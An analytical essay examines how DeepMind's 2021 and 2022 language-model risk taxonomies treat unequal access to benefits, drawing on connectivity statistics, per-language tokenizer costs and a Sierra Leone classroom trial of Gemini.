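# Unequal access to language models as a risk in DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 taxonomies

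## The DeepMind taxonomy and the place of unequal access in it

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it can write a letter, answer a question or produce computer code by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A risk taxonomy sorts the ways a technology may cause harm into groups of related risks. In December 2021 DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models. The last is "Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints". It concerns people who would like to benefit from language models but lack the necessary device, internet connection, language or skill. A shorter version of the taxonomy, presented in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and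 transparency, gives this risk a different status.

A model of this type gives a sequence of T pieces of text, w1 to wT, the probability p(w1) · p(w2 | w1) · … · p(wT | w1, …, wT−1), where each factor is the chance of one piece given all the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, until text from a large collection gets a high probability. A language with little text online contributes little to that adjustment, which is one reason a model can be fluent in English and poor in other languages. This complicates the question of who has access to the model.

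### How DeepMind made the taxonomy

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues worked on *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), the longer of the two texts, from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They started from the view that anyone who develops a powerful technology should assess what may go wrong with it, an approach they call responsible innovation. They wanted to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public discussion, and to point research groups towards risks they could reduce.

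DeepMind released the report together with a paper on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model, and a paper on a more efficient model design. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), which announced all three, described the taxonomy as an essential step towards understanding the risks and warned that focusing on a single risk in isolation can make other problems worse. The taxonomy thus came from a developer of the technology, and all 23 of its authors worked at DeepMind, three of them also with a university affiliation.

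The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), gives the clearer account of the method. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues held workshops and discussions in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines tried to identify problems before they occur, a practice called horizon scanning. They then reviewed the literature to understand the risks better and to look for gaps, reading philosophy, political science, gender studies and technical research on language models, as well as policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. They name case studies and interviews as methods for later work. Leaving these for later is a real limitation for a risk about exclusion. DeepMind researchers have plenty of devices, connections and skill, so the taxonomy's information about people who lack them is largely second-hand.

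Both versions of the taxonomy have six areas. The first in the 2021 report is discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, which includes stereotypes and offensive language. Information hazards are harms from true information, such as a private address that a model discloses. Misinformation harms come from false or poor information. Malicious uses involve people who intend to cause harm, for instance with scams or disinformation. Human-computer interaction harms arise in conversation with a system that seems human. The sixth area, "Automation, access, and environmental harms", includes the entry on unequal access.

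The authors limited the list to the risks of operating language models. They left out the risks of training them, such as the working conditions of people who label data, the ethics of hardware supply chains and most of the environmental impact of training. They also excluded systems that combine language with vision or robotics, capabilities they expected to be several years away, and risks that depend on one specific application.

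Unequal access is hard to assign to either training or operation alone. A speaker of a neglected language encounters the problem during operation, when she tries to use a model, but the cause is the choice of languages for training. Weidinger and colleagues give that choice as an example of a design decision that the access entry should inform.

The taxonomy also excludes the benefits of language models. Their analysis was left to separate work, which the authors thought necessary for weighing benefits against harms overall. This exclusion is harder to reconcile with the entry on unequal access, because the seriousness of unequal access depends on how large the benefits are. Someone without an internet connection loses little if a language model is a toy, but a great deal if it is a good tutor or doctor. The taxonomy therefore identifies a gap but provides no way to estimate its size.

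### The sixth area

The area covers four risks: environmental harms from operating language models, increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality, damage to creative economies, and disparate access. The overview table in the 2021 report lists one mechanism for all four, which is that language models "underpin widely used downstream applications that disproportionately benefit some groups rather than others". This nearly restates the problem of unequal access, and it explains very little about the water and electricity that data centres consume. In the 2022 paper, the applications "disproportionately benefit and harm different groups", which fits the environmental risk somewhat better.

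Risks in the sixth area arise from how a whole economy takes up the technology. In most of the other areas, they arise from the model or its user, as when the training data contain toxic speech, the model gives a high probability to a false sentence, or someone uses it for fraud. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that many risks in the sixth area are "more abstract or indirect" than the rest and depend on broader commercial, economic and social factors, so the relative impact of language models is uncertain and difficult to forecast. They added that this makes the risks no less pressing.

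The difference also affected how the 2021 report could illustrate the risks. Elsewhere in the report, a short question and answer accompanies each risk. In one, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals but fails to answer the same question in Czech. The sixth area has no such examples because, according to a footnote, its risks do not suit the format. A tester can find a slur or a false statement by reading a model's output, but a person who cannot access the model leaves no output to read. Evidence of their exclusion has to come from outside the model, for example from surveys of use or records of internet coverage.

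### Access and the neighbouring risks

The first area includes "Lower performance for some languages and social groups", a risk that is easy to confuse with the access entry. It concerns how well a model works for the people who use it or whom it writes about, while the access entry concerns who can use a model and gain from it. A farmer with no phone or computer lacks access even if the model is excellent in his language, whereas an engineer with a laptop who gets worse answers in Swahili than in English is affected by lower performance.

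Weidinger and colleagues' definition of lower performance covers differences between languages, dialects and slang, as well as differences that follow a user's social class, education, age or speech impairment. They point out that anti-discrimination law in many countries does not cover class or education, so users disadvantaged on those grounds may have no legal remedy. They also cite tests in which the GPT and T5 models performed better in English than in other languages, and a study that found speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft worked less well for African American speakers than for white speakers.

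Language falls under both the performance risk and the access risk. The access entry's heading does not mention language, but its first sentence lists it alongside internet access, skill and hardware. Which risk applies depends largely on how poorly the model handles a language. A model that is somewhat worse in a language is less useful to its speakers. If it produces nothing useful in that language, the effect on someone who speaks no other is much the same as having no internet connection. A bilingual speaker can switch to English, with some loss of ease and expression, so the same weakness may be a performance problem for her and an access problem for a neighbour who speaks only that language.

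Weidinger and colleagues connect the two entries. Under lower performance, they write that a model's strength in certain languages may make it easier or harder for some groups to develop or obtain applications, and they refer the reader to the access entry for the economic effects. In 2021, the main example in the access entry was that developers build for groups whom a model already serves well, so the example of unequal access began with unequal performance. In 2022, they replaced it with an example about broadband and computing requirements, which separates the two risks more clearly. Their 2021 discussion of causes had traced both risks to the accessibility of applications that developers build on a model. They also mentioned developers and users with little purchasing power there, although the heading of the access entry leaves out cost.

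Wide access also conflicts with one remedy for malicious use. The 2022 paper's primary defence against disinformation is to limit and monitor use of the models. The paper warns that a remedy for one risk can aggravate another, and gives the example of methods for reducing toxic language, which can disadvantage marginalised groups. Restricted release seems to be another example, since it may keep a model from fraudsters but also from many people with ordinary uses for it.

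### What changed between the two versions

The same 23 people wrote both texts, and the 2022 paper is about a quarter as long as the 2021 report. The 2022 paper keeps the six risk areas but renames two of them. Both texts label every risk as either "observed" or "anticipated", and the table below gives the number of entries with each label.

| Area in 2021 | Area in 2022 | Observed / anticipated, 2021 | Observed / anticipated, 2022 |
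|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Information Hazards | Information Hazards | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Misinformation Harms | Misinformation Harms | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Malicious Uses | Malicious Uses | 0 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human-Computer Interaction Harms | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| Automation, access, and environmental harms | Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
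| Total | | 11 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

Weidinger and colleagues still report twenty-one risks in 2022, but the text has only twenty headed entries. They merged the risk that a model leads users to unethical acts into the entry on material harm, reduced three entries on private and sensitive information to two, and gave manipulation in conversation its own entry.

The new name of the sixth area drops both "automation" and "access". The access entry kept its exact heading and its place at the end of the list, but readers can no longer tell from the names of the six areas alone that access is among the risks.

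The change of label is more substantial. In the 2021 report, an observed risk is one that has already appeared, and a standard line under each describes it as a well-documented problem that needs a mitigation strategy. An anticipated risk still requires analysis of its likelihood and the circumstances in which it would occur. A later paper by DeepMind researchers, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), similarly distinguishes established from emerging risks. Neither "observed" nor "anticipated" measures severity. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, uses risk to mean "the magnitude and likelihood of harm", and a risk can be observed in DeepMind's sense while its magnitude remains unknown.

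The 2021 taxonomy lists unequal access as an observed risk, and the 2022 taxonomy lists it as an anticipated one. No other risk moved from observed to anticipated. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, with evidence that readers could not tell synthetic fake news from fake news written by people.

Weidinger and colleagues give no reason for relabelling the access entry. The 2022 paper does not list its revisions, and it cites the 2021 report on a different question, who should set thresholds for acceptable performance. But the definition of observed risks did change. In 2022 they are risks that have "already been evidenced in LMs", which, read strictly, rules out evidence from other technologies.

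The stricter definition could explain the move, because there was little evidence for the entry. The 2021 report's table of references lists only one work for it, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Bender and colleagues argue that most language technology serves people who already have the most privilege, and they ask who can both afford a device with Alexa or Siri and comfortably speak a language variety that it handles. The argument is reasonable, but they don't count who benefits from language models, and Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that most existing chatbots and voice assistants did not rely on such models. The question also combines price, which affects access, with dialect, which mainly affects performance.

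This explanation remains a conjecture, and the 2022 paper does not apply the stricter definition evenly. It still classifies gender and ethnic stereotypes in conversational agents as an observed risk, although much of the evidence comes from commercial voice assistants. Its closing table also has a column for evidence of each risk in large-scale language models, which cites Bender and colleagues for "Unequally distributed benefit". The same column cites sources for other anticipated risks, so this citation does not show which label the authors thought correct.

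The 2022 paper discusses evidence and mitigation for observed risks and outlines anticipated risks in less detail. Unequal access is classed as an anticipated risk, so its entry is a single paragraph with no remedies of its own. For the sixth area as a whole, the paper suggests measures including inclusive design of applications, programmes to develop new skills, and monitoring of social and economic effects.

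The 2022 paper still classifies lower performance as an observed risk, but treats unequal access as a forecast. This is odd if access means only having a device and a connection, since Bender and colleagues had already pointed out that internet access is unevenly distributed, and nobody seriously disputed it. There was still no evidence for the next step in the argument, that language models bring benefits which people without access miss, and that existing inequalities grow as a result.

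## How limits on access are said to cause harm

It takes several steps to get from a person who cannot use a language model to a more unequal world. Weidinger and colleagues covered them in 2021 in a few sentences. Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People benefit from a language model only if they meet certain conditions, such as having a device and an internet connection.
2. Some people who would like to use a model do not meet these conditions.
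3. Other people do meet them, and gain from the model.
4. The people who gain are mostly those who were better off already.
5. Existing inequality therefore persists or grows.

The conclusion that unequal access increases inequality depends on the people who gain already being better off, a point mentioned only in passing. For example, access to a model available only in refugee camps would be very unequal, but the model would probably make the world more equal.

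The taxonomies also vary in whether they describe unequal access as maintaining inequality or worsening it. In the 2021 entry, unequal access may "perpetuate" global inequities, while the introduction to the sixth area uses the word "deepening". Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2022 of "exacerbating economic inequalities". Perpetuating a gap only means leaving it as it is, which a technology that nobody used would also do. "Deepening" and "exacerbating" make the stronger claim that the gap widens.

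Suppose that a richer group earns R on average and a poorer group P, that shares r and p of the two groups have access to a model, and that access is worth G a year to each person who has it. The difference between the average incomes is then

(R − P) + (r − p) · G.

If access to a language model raises each user's income by the same amount, and access is more common in the richer of two groups, the difference between the groups' average incomes grows. The ratio between them may still fall. For example, suppose the groups have average incomes of $50,000 and $10,000 and access rates of 90% and 30%, and access adds $1,000 to each user's income. The difference rises from $40,000 to $40,600, but the ratio falls from 5 to about 4.94. If access instead adds 10% to each user's income, the ratio rises to about 5.3. So whether unequal access increases inequality depends on how people measure inequality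 and on which users gain most from a model.

How much harm limited access causes depends on the benefits of language models, which the taxonomy leaves out. Weidinger and colleagues do say they see "tremendous potential" in language models, and in the entry on lower performance they tie their concern about social inequities to models that people expect to bring great benefits. They rely on the same expectation in the entry on access but don't defend it.

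### The constraints

The entry's text adds internet access and language to the constraints in its heading but leaves out software. Neither version explains what "software" means here. It could mean a phone's operating system that is too old for an application, an interface that a blind person cannot operate, or the lack of any suitable application. The last reading fits the main example from 2021, which concerns people for whom developers build few good applications.

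A fast connection is no use without a device, and neither helps someone whose language the model cannot handle. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that language-driven technology may help people who cannot read or who have learning disabilities, presumably by letting them speak and listen. But they can benefit only if they already have the hardware, the connection and the skill to operate the system. Poor literacy often goes together with poverty, so many of the people this technology could help most would be among the last to get it. The 2022 paper omits this example, the only one in the entry where a language model makes access easier.

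A person may also benefit from a language model without being able to use one. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish wide use of a technology from wide distribution of its benefits. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using a drug discovery system, for example, and others could use it to design toxins, so it may be best to restrict the system and make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them. Similarly, a nurse with a laptop could use a language model for a whole village.

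This weakens the first step of the argument, though how much depends on the benefit. Seger and colleagues also mention people with little education or a limited grasp of the relevant language, who could use ChatGPT to draft a formal complaint. Someone else could write the letter for them, but they would then depend on that person's time and discretion, which may be a problem if the complaint is about a local official and the helper is related to that official.

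Seger and colleagues treat the distribution of profits from AI separately from the distribution of its use. They cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who worries that most of the value from AI could go to a few companies on the American West Coast. In that case, income inequality could rise even if everybody had access to a model.

### Two feedback loops

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a feedback loop, a process whose result strengthens its cause. It starts with developers, who may find it easier to build applications for groups whom the model already serves reliably. Other groups then get fewer good applications, and developers who do want to serve them still have to work with a model that makes more mistakes for those groups. The authors conclude that poorer populations may be less able to benefit from innovation.

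The taxonomies describe a chain of causes, which becomes a loop only if the shortage of applications also holds back the model. Their entry on lower performance suggests how that could happen. Large datasets, institutions that can pay for training and commercial reasons to develop products are more common for English and Mandarin Chinese than for other languages. For Javanese, which more than 80 million people speak, nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data. Users can also conceal a model's weakness by adapting to it. Indian users often switch between languages according to mood and context, and the taxonomies suggest that they may keep to whichever language a tool handles best instead of reporting its shortcomings. A company that sees little use of its product in Javanese has little reason to collect Javanese text, so its next model will probably be weak in Javanese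 too.

The example also begins with groups for whom a model is less accurate and ends with "poorer populations", though these are different sets of people. The report's own illustration of a poorly served language is Czech, but most Czech speakers live in a fairly rich country, and many poor people in the United States speak English. The loop widens the gap between rich and poor only to the extent that people with low incomes also speak poorly served languages.

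Weidinger and colleagues replaced this example in 2022. In the new one, poor broadband or a lack of computing power may keep productivity tools such as personal virtual assistants from "poorer or more remote populations", so mostly wealthier and more advantaged groups would reap the economic benefits. The paper again does not explain how those benefits would lead back to better access, but the link is easier to infer here. People who earn more can pay for a better connection and a newer device, which gives them an advantage with the next tool as well. This explanation fits remote populations less well, since a prosperous farmer may have no broadband because no company has laid a cable to her valley.

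The effect of limited computing power also depends on how people use models. Someone who uses a model over the internet needs little computing power of her own, because the model runs in the provider's data centre. She needs much more to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on her own hardware. Developers need computing power to train or adapt models, and the same paper notes that the cost of this and the technical skill required make it harder for outsiders to assess and reduce risks. A shortage of computing power may therefore matter less to the ordinary user of a virtual assistant than to a small firm that wants to build one for a neglected language.

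Neither process has to continue indefinitely. If devices, connections and models become cheaper faster than incomes diverge, latecomers can catch up. The authors do not estimate how fast either process moves, so both loops are possible, but their strength is unknown.

### The claim about global inequality

Both versions of the entry end by claiming that technological progress is the biggest single driver of increasing global income inequality. This is the only support from economics for the last step of the argument, and it rests on one article, *Rising Income Inequality* (Jaumotte, Lall and Papageorgiou, 2013). The article studied 51 countries from 1981 to 2003, when income inequality rose in most countries, to find how far trade and financial globalisation explained the rise. It estimated that technological progress had a greater impact than globalisation did. The overall effect of globalisation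 was limited because its parts worked against each other, with trade tending to reduce inequality.

The article concerns inequality within countries. Global income inequality usually means inequality among all the people of the world, which also depends on differences between countries, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, in a world of four people, two might live in a rich country and earn 10 each, while the other two live in a poor country and earn 1 each. If incomes later change to 10 and 12 in the rich country and 4 and 6 in the poor one, inequality has risen within both countries but fallen in the world as a whole. The world's Gini coefficient, a measure that is 0 when all incomes are the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, falls from 0.41 to 0.22.

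Jaumotte and colleagues therefore do not support the claim as most readers would understand it. A more generous reading is that "global" means inequality rose within countries around the world, which is close to what they studied. The citation then fits the 2022 example reasonably well, since richer and poorer people in the same country often have different connections. But it gives little support to the 2021 concern about global inequities, which is largely about differences between countries.

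Even within countries, a link between technology and inequality does not show that lack of access causes the inequality. New technology can raise the pay of some workers and replace others, including people who use it every day. The article would fit at least as well in a neighbouring entry, where Weidinger and colleagues describe this mechanism, with language models creating a few well-paid jobs in research and many poorly paid jobs checking a model's output.

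### Whether missing a benefit is a harm

Even if the argument works and the gap widens, whether this counts as a harm depends on what the excluded person's situation is compared with. One example is a tailor in a village without broadband who would like to use a language model to answer customers and write advertisements.

A business owner without access to a language model is no worse off than she was before companies released them, since she had none then either. A common philosophical account of harm instead compares her situation with how she would have fared if the models had not been released, and by that comparison too her situation is much the same. This changes if other people's use of the model affects her. A rival in the next town may win her customers with better advertisements, or the local authority may replace its office with a chatbot. She is then worse off than before, which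 people would ordinarily call harm. Weidinger and colleagues raise the second possibility in their discussion of lower performance, where they mention language technologies that allocate resources or provide essential services.

Bender and colleagues argue that people without access can also lose because risks and benefits "do not accrue to the same people". They cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The effects of climate change reach the world's most marginalised communities first. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is producing similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.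 They argue that such communities are "doubly" punished, since they are the least likely to benefit from the models and the most likely to be harmed by their environmental effects.

For the access entry, Weidinger and colleagues cite Bender and colleagues, who argue that it is unfair for people to suffer environmental harm from language models that don't benefit them. One model's emissions are far too small to flood an island, so the argument has to be about the industry as a whole. It concerns fairness more than measurable damage, but it does describe people who are harmed. The access entry keeps only the missing benefit and leaves out the environmental half of the argument, which most clearly describes a harm. Environmental harm has its own entry, though the harm from training falls mostly outside the taxonomy.

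Compared with other people, however, the tailor falls behind as soon as they gain, even if nothing in her own life changes. Weidinger and colleagues count "increasing social inequalities" among the harms of the sixth area. The difficulty with this comparison is that taking the model away from everyone would remove the harm without helping the tailor, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The comparison is more convincing where a person's relative position has consequences, as when she competes for a job or a customer.

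The last way to judge whether limited access harms someone is to compare their position with the one that justice requires. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) draws such a standard from John Rawls's political philosophy. Gabriel also co-wrote both versions of the taxonomy. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities in goods such as income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect are just only if they work to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged. A technology that makes the most disadvantaged person worse off in absolute terms fails this standard, whatever its other merits. The full principle also requires AI systems to make the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would.

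The tailor's case passes the weaker test as long as nobody takes her customers, but it may fail the full test. If developers could have made a version that works in her language over a slow connection, and it would have helped people in her position more, she has a complaint of justice about a benefit she never had. She has no such complaint if that version would have harmed the worst-off in other ways more than it helped them.

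This framework is the best available basis for the access entry, but its reach is limited. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Gabriel argues that AI now belongs to that structure where it helps decide who gets parole, welfare or a loan, but concedes that attempts to extend the principles to a wider set of systems are "somewhat inconclusive". The principles clearly cover a model that handles welfare claims, but it is doubtful whether they cover one that writes advertisements for tailors. They also concern the members of a single society, so a villager's complaint against a developer in another country needs a further argument.

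The 2021 report comes closest to this third comparison. Weidinger and colleagues define allocational harm as harm that occurs when resources and opportunities are "unfairly allocated between social groups", and in the access entry they write that considerations of justice bear on the global distribution of benefits and risks. They refer to Bender and colleagues for the details. They acknowledge that almost any breakthrough technology spreads its benefits unevenly, but they do not name a principle for distinguishing an unfair distribution from a merely uneven one.

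### When inclusion does not help

The argument so far assumes that people who lack access would be better off with it. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) question this in *Provocation* with an imagined case about image-generating models. Thuy, an activist for cultural preservation in Vietnam, labels photographs of Vietnamese artefacts for a technology company that wants its model to depict her culture accurately. The company pays her once and gives her no share in the data or the model. It then charges for the improved product, so her community has to buy back the results of her work. An unreliable internet connection or a poorly designed interface may prevent some people from using it at all.

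Better images can also cause harm. A textbook publisher that can generate accurate pictures of Vietnamese culture may stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people, and others can use the model for impersonation or misinformation. Dalal and colleagues object to vague promises that marginalised communities will benefit from participating, but stress that they do not oppose involving these communities.

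The case is hypothetical but based on its authors' experience of such projects. Part of it supports the access entry, since paywalls, bad connections and awkward interfaces all limit access. The rest is a real objection to treating inclusion as sufficient, because even with full access to the model, Thuy's community could lose income and control over how others portray it.

The wording of the entry allows a partial reply. Weidinger and colleagues are concerned with people and groups "who would like to use" language models. A community that refuses to supply its data, or has no interest in a chatbot, does not suffer disparate access in this sense, and the entry does not imply that anyone should persuade it to join. The reply does not cover Thuy, because she is excited to take part and wants what the company offers, though she may regret the terms later. What people want is an uncertain guide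 in other cases too. They may never have heard of a tool that would help them, or may ask for one only because a public office has stopped answering the telephone.

### The remedies in the two texts

Both texts contain proposals that apply to unequal access. Of the constraints on access, developers have the most control over language, because they choose which languages to train on. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues suggested participatory projects to create better datasets, as well as funding for particular applications. They also discussed a workaround in which a system translates a question into English, generates an answer and translates it back. This may help, but a term can have different associations in the two languages, and the answer may suit an English speaker better than the person who asked.

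In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues proposed measures for the whole sixth area. These include programmes to develop new skills, which address the skill constraint directly if they teach people to use the models rather than only retraining workers who have lost their jobs. Inclusive design of applications could deal with difficult interfaces. More efficient models, which Weidinger and colleagues recommend mainly to save energy, might also run on cheaper hardware. They also recommend economic policy, but propose nothing specific for people who have no device or connection. Seger and colleagues say more directly what wider use requires: lower prices, simpler interfaces and, in some regions, better internet infrastructure.

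Both versions of the taxonomy place much of the responsibility for reducing risks on the organisations that develop language models. This suits the 2021 example, since a laboratory can decide to train on more Javanese, better than the 2022 example of broadband. A laboratory can make its model work over a slow connection, but governments and telephone companies decide whether a village has a connection.

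## What has been measured about each constraint

### Connections and devices

Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are offline, about a quarter of the world's population, although 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G signal (ITU, 2026). Even if everyone outside that range is offline, they make up only about 250 million of the 2 billion, and the rest are offline for reasons other than coverage.

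The constraint is often money. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the 2% that ITU cites as a recognised affordability target. Someone who earns half the average would have to spend about 12% of their income. Only 57% of people aged ten or over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. Internet use is 32% in low-income countries and 93% in high-income ones. The claim that people with access were mostly better off already is therefore true of connections when countries are compared.

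The gap is closing slowly. The share of people online rose from 74% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. ITU revises its past estimates, and has lowered its count of people offline in 2025 from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. Comparing the 2026 figure for people offline with the original 2025 estimate therefore makes the improvement look twice as large as it was.

Smartphones are becoming more expensive. The market research company IDC forecasts that the average smartphone will cost 28.7% more in 2026 than it did in 2025, and that a further increase of 16.5% will bring the figure to $682 in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, about 42% of the total. IDC expects these shipments to fall to 180 million in 2027, or 19% of the total. It had previously forecast 285 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's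 *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

These figures probably exaggerate how many people will go without a phone. GeekRadar points out that the average price rises when the cheapest models disappear, even if every other phone costs the same as before. A phone that goes from $190 to $210 also drops out of the under-$200 count, though many of its buyers will pay the extra $20. Shipment figures also leave out second-hand phones and old ones that people keep for longer. Still, IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%.

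The main cause is demand from AI data centres, whose orders now take about half of the available capacity for making memory chips. Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up so much of their cost. In early 2026 it accounted for 59% of the cost of parts in phones under $400, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026).

The access entry concerns only a missed benefit, but a woman who can no longer afford a phone because data centres have bought the memory chips is worse off than before, even if she never wanted to use a language model. The effect may be temporary, since IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028.

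### Language and the price of tokens

Companies usually charge developers for using a language model by the token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes. The model's makers fix the list of possible tokens before they train it. In the usual method, a program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample. It joins that pair into a new token, then repeats this until the list is full. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay in fragments. In a rare script, one letter may take several tokens.

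Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested how much the sample matters by building lists of 50,000 tokens from French and English parliamentary text. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English for the same content when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Raising the share to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest share is therefore enough to remove most of the gap, at least when there are only two languages. A commercial model has to divide one list among many languages and computer code.

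Serval's measurements on real models also allow a worked example. They use 1,997 sentences of English news with professional translations, and one of the tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, is OpenAI's o200k, which GPT-4o uses. The English text comes to 51,860 tokens. Hindi takes 1.61 times as many, or about 83,500, and Khmer 3.24 times as many, or about 168,000. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, give GPT-4o's price in May 2026 as $2.50 per million tokens of input. Feeding the same news to the model therefore costs:

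- English: 51,860 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.13
- Hindi: 83,500 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.21
- Khmer: 168,000 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.42

A Khmer speaker pays more than three times as much as an English speaker, but the sums are small. Roy and colleagues calculate that short programming questions cost 7 cents more per thousand requests in Bengali than in English, and 18 cents more in Yoruba, counting input alone. Few individuals would notice the difference, but it matters more to a firm that handles millions of requests, and in long conversations, where an application may resend the whole history with every message. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation passes that point at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41, and between those turns each French message costs 2.8 times as much as the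 English one.

Extra tokens also use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Roy and colleagues estimate that a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens hold in English, and as much in Yoruba as 54,000 tokens hold in English. For a pupil working in Yoruba with an AI tutor, the start of the lesson would fall outside the window much sooner than for one working in English.

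Two studies cover more African languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared tokens per word instead, in 20 African languages. The table gives each result for OpenAI's o200k as a multiple of the English figure.

| Language | Câmara: same legal text | Serval: same news text | Roy and colleagues: same programming lessons | Somide: tokens per word |
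|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.72 | – |
| Bengali | 1.69 | – | 1.56 | – |
| Wolof | 1.77 | 1.62 | – | 1.52 |
| Zulu | 1.62 | – | – | 2.26 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | – | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | – | – | 7.36 |

Studies that compare the same text in different languages broadly agree. Tokens per word is a poor guide to cost, because languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing. It overstates the cost of Zulu, which uses one long word where English uses several, and understates the cost of Yoruba.

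The same problem affects Somide's estimates of yearly bills. A service with a million requests a month on GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, but the figures compare equal numbers of words rather than equal content. Somide also assumes that every request and answer is 1,000 words long, far more than most customers write to a bank.

The gap in token counts between languages has narrowed since researchers first measured it. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues showed in the same year that this raised what speakers of some languages paid for commercial models. On Câmara's legal text, Hindi needed 5.41 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer, but only 1.53 times as many with its 2024 one. The ratio fell less for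 Amharic, from 9.99 to 6.76, and for Yoruba, from 4.63 to 3.14. On some current tokenizers, the largest gaps are still about as wide as those measured in 2023. Serval found that Khmer needs 14 times as many tokens as English on Mistral's tokenizer.

Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, also reports that a tokenizer built for Portuguese needs fewer tokens than six international ones for 11 of 13 languages of the Global South written in Latin script. The figures don't show this, because they divide each language's token count by the count for English on the same tokenizer. That ratio also falls when English needs more tokens. Serval produced a ratio of about 0.75 for French this way, by training the tokenizer on too little English. To show that Guarani or Quechua needs fewer tokens, Câmara would need to compare their token counts directly between tokenizers.

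It is less clear whether speakers of languages that need more tokens also get worse answers. Somide compared the token multiples with GPT-4o's scores on three sets of test questions in 15 African languages and found no significant correlation. GPT-4o scored 59% on average in Amharic, which has by far the highest multiple, and 37% in Wolof, which has a low one. Lundin and colleagues, whose result Serval cites, did find a correlation in 16 African languages, with more tokens per word predicting lower accuracy. Somide attributes the Wolof score to the model having seen very little Wolof in training, which seems right, and a more efficient tokenizer would not make up for that missing training data.

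### Who gains once access is given

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial in 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI, which led the evaluation, tested whether pupils learn more mathematics when teachers use Guided Learning, a setting in which Gemini responds with questions and hints instead of answers. The trial removed the constraints on connection and hardware, then measured who benefited.

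The researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other half continued their usual lessons. Each group had 24 classes, and all the teachers had the same one-day training. Pupils worked in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes, and a monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with faults. An outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

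Classes with Gemini improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is so large for eight weeks partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year. With only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027, which is close to no effect, to 0.488, nearly twice the estimate.

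Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil's first test score exceeded the average. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google DeepMind acknowledged this in Ghahramani (2026), *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and said the tools should do most for the pupils who need them most.

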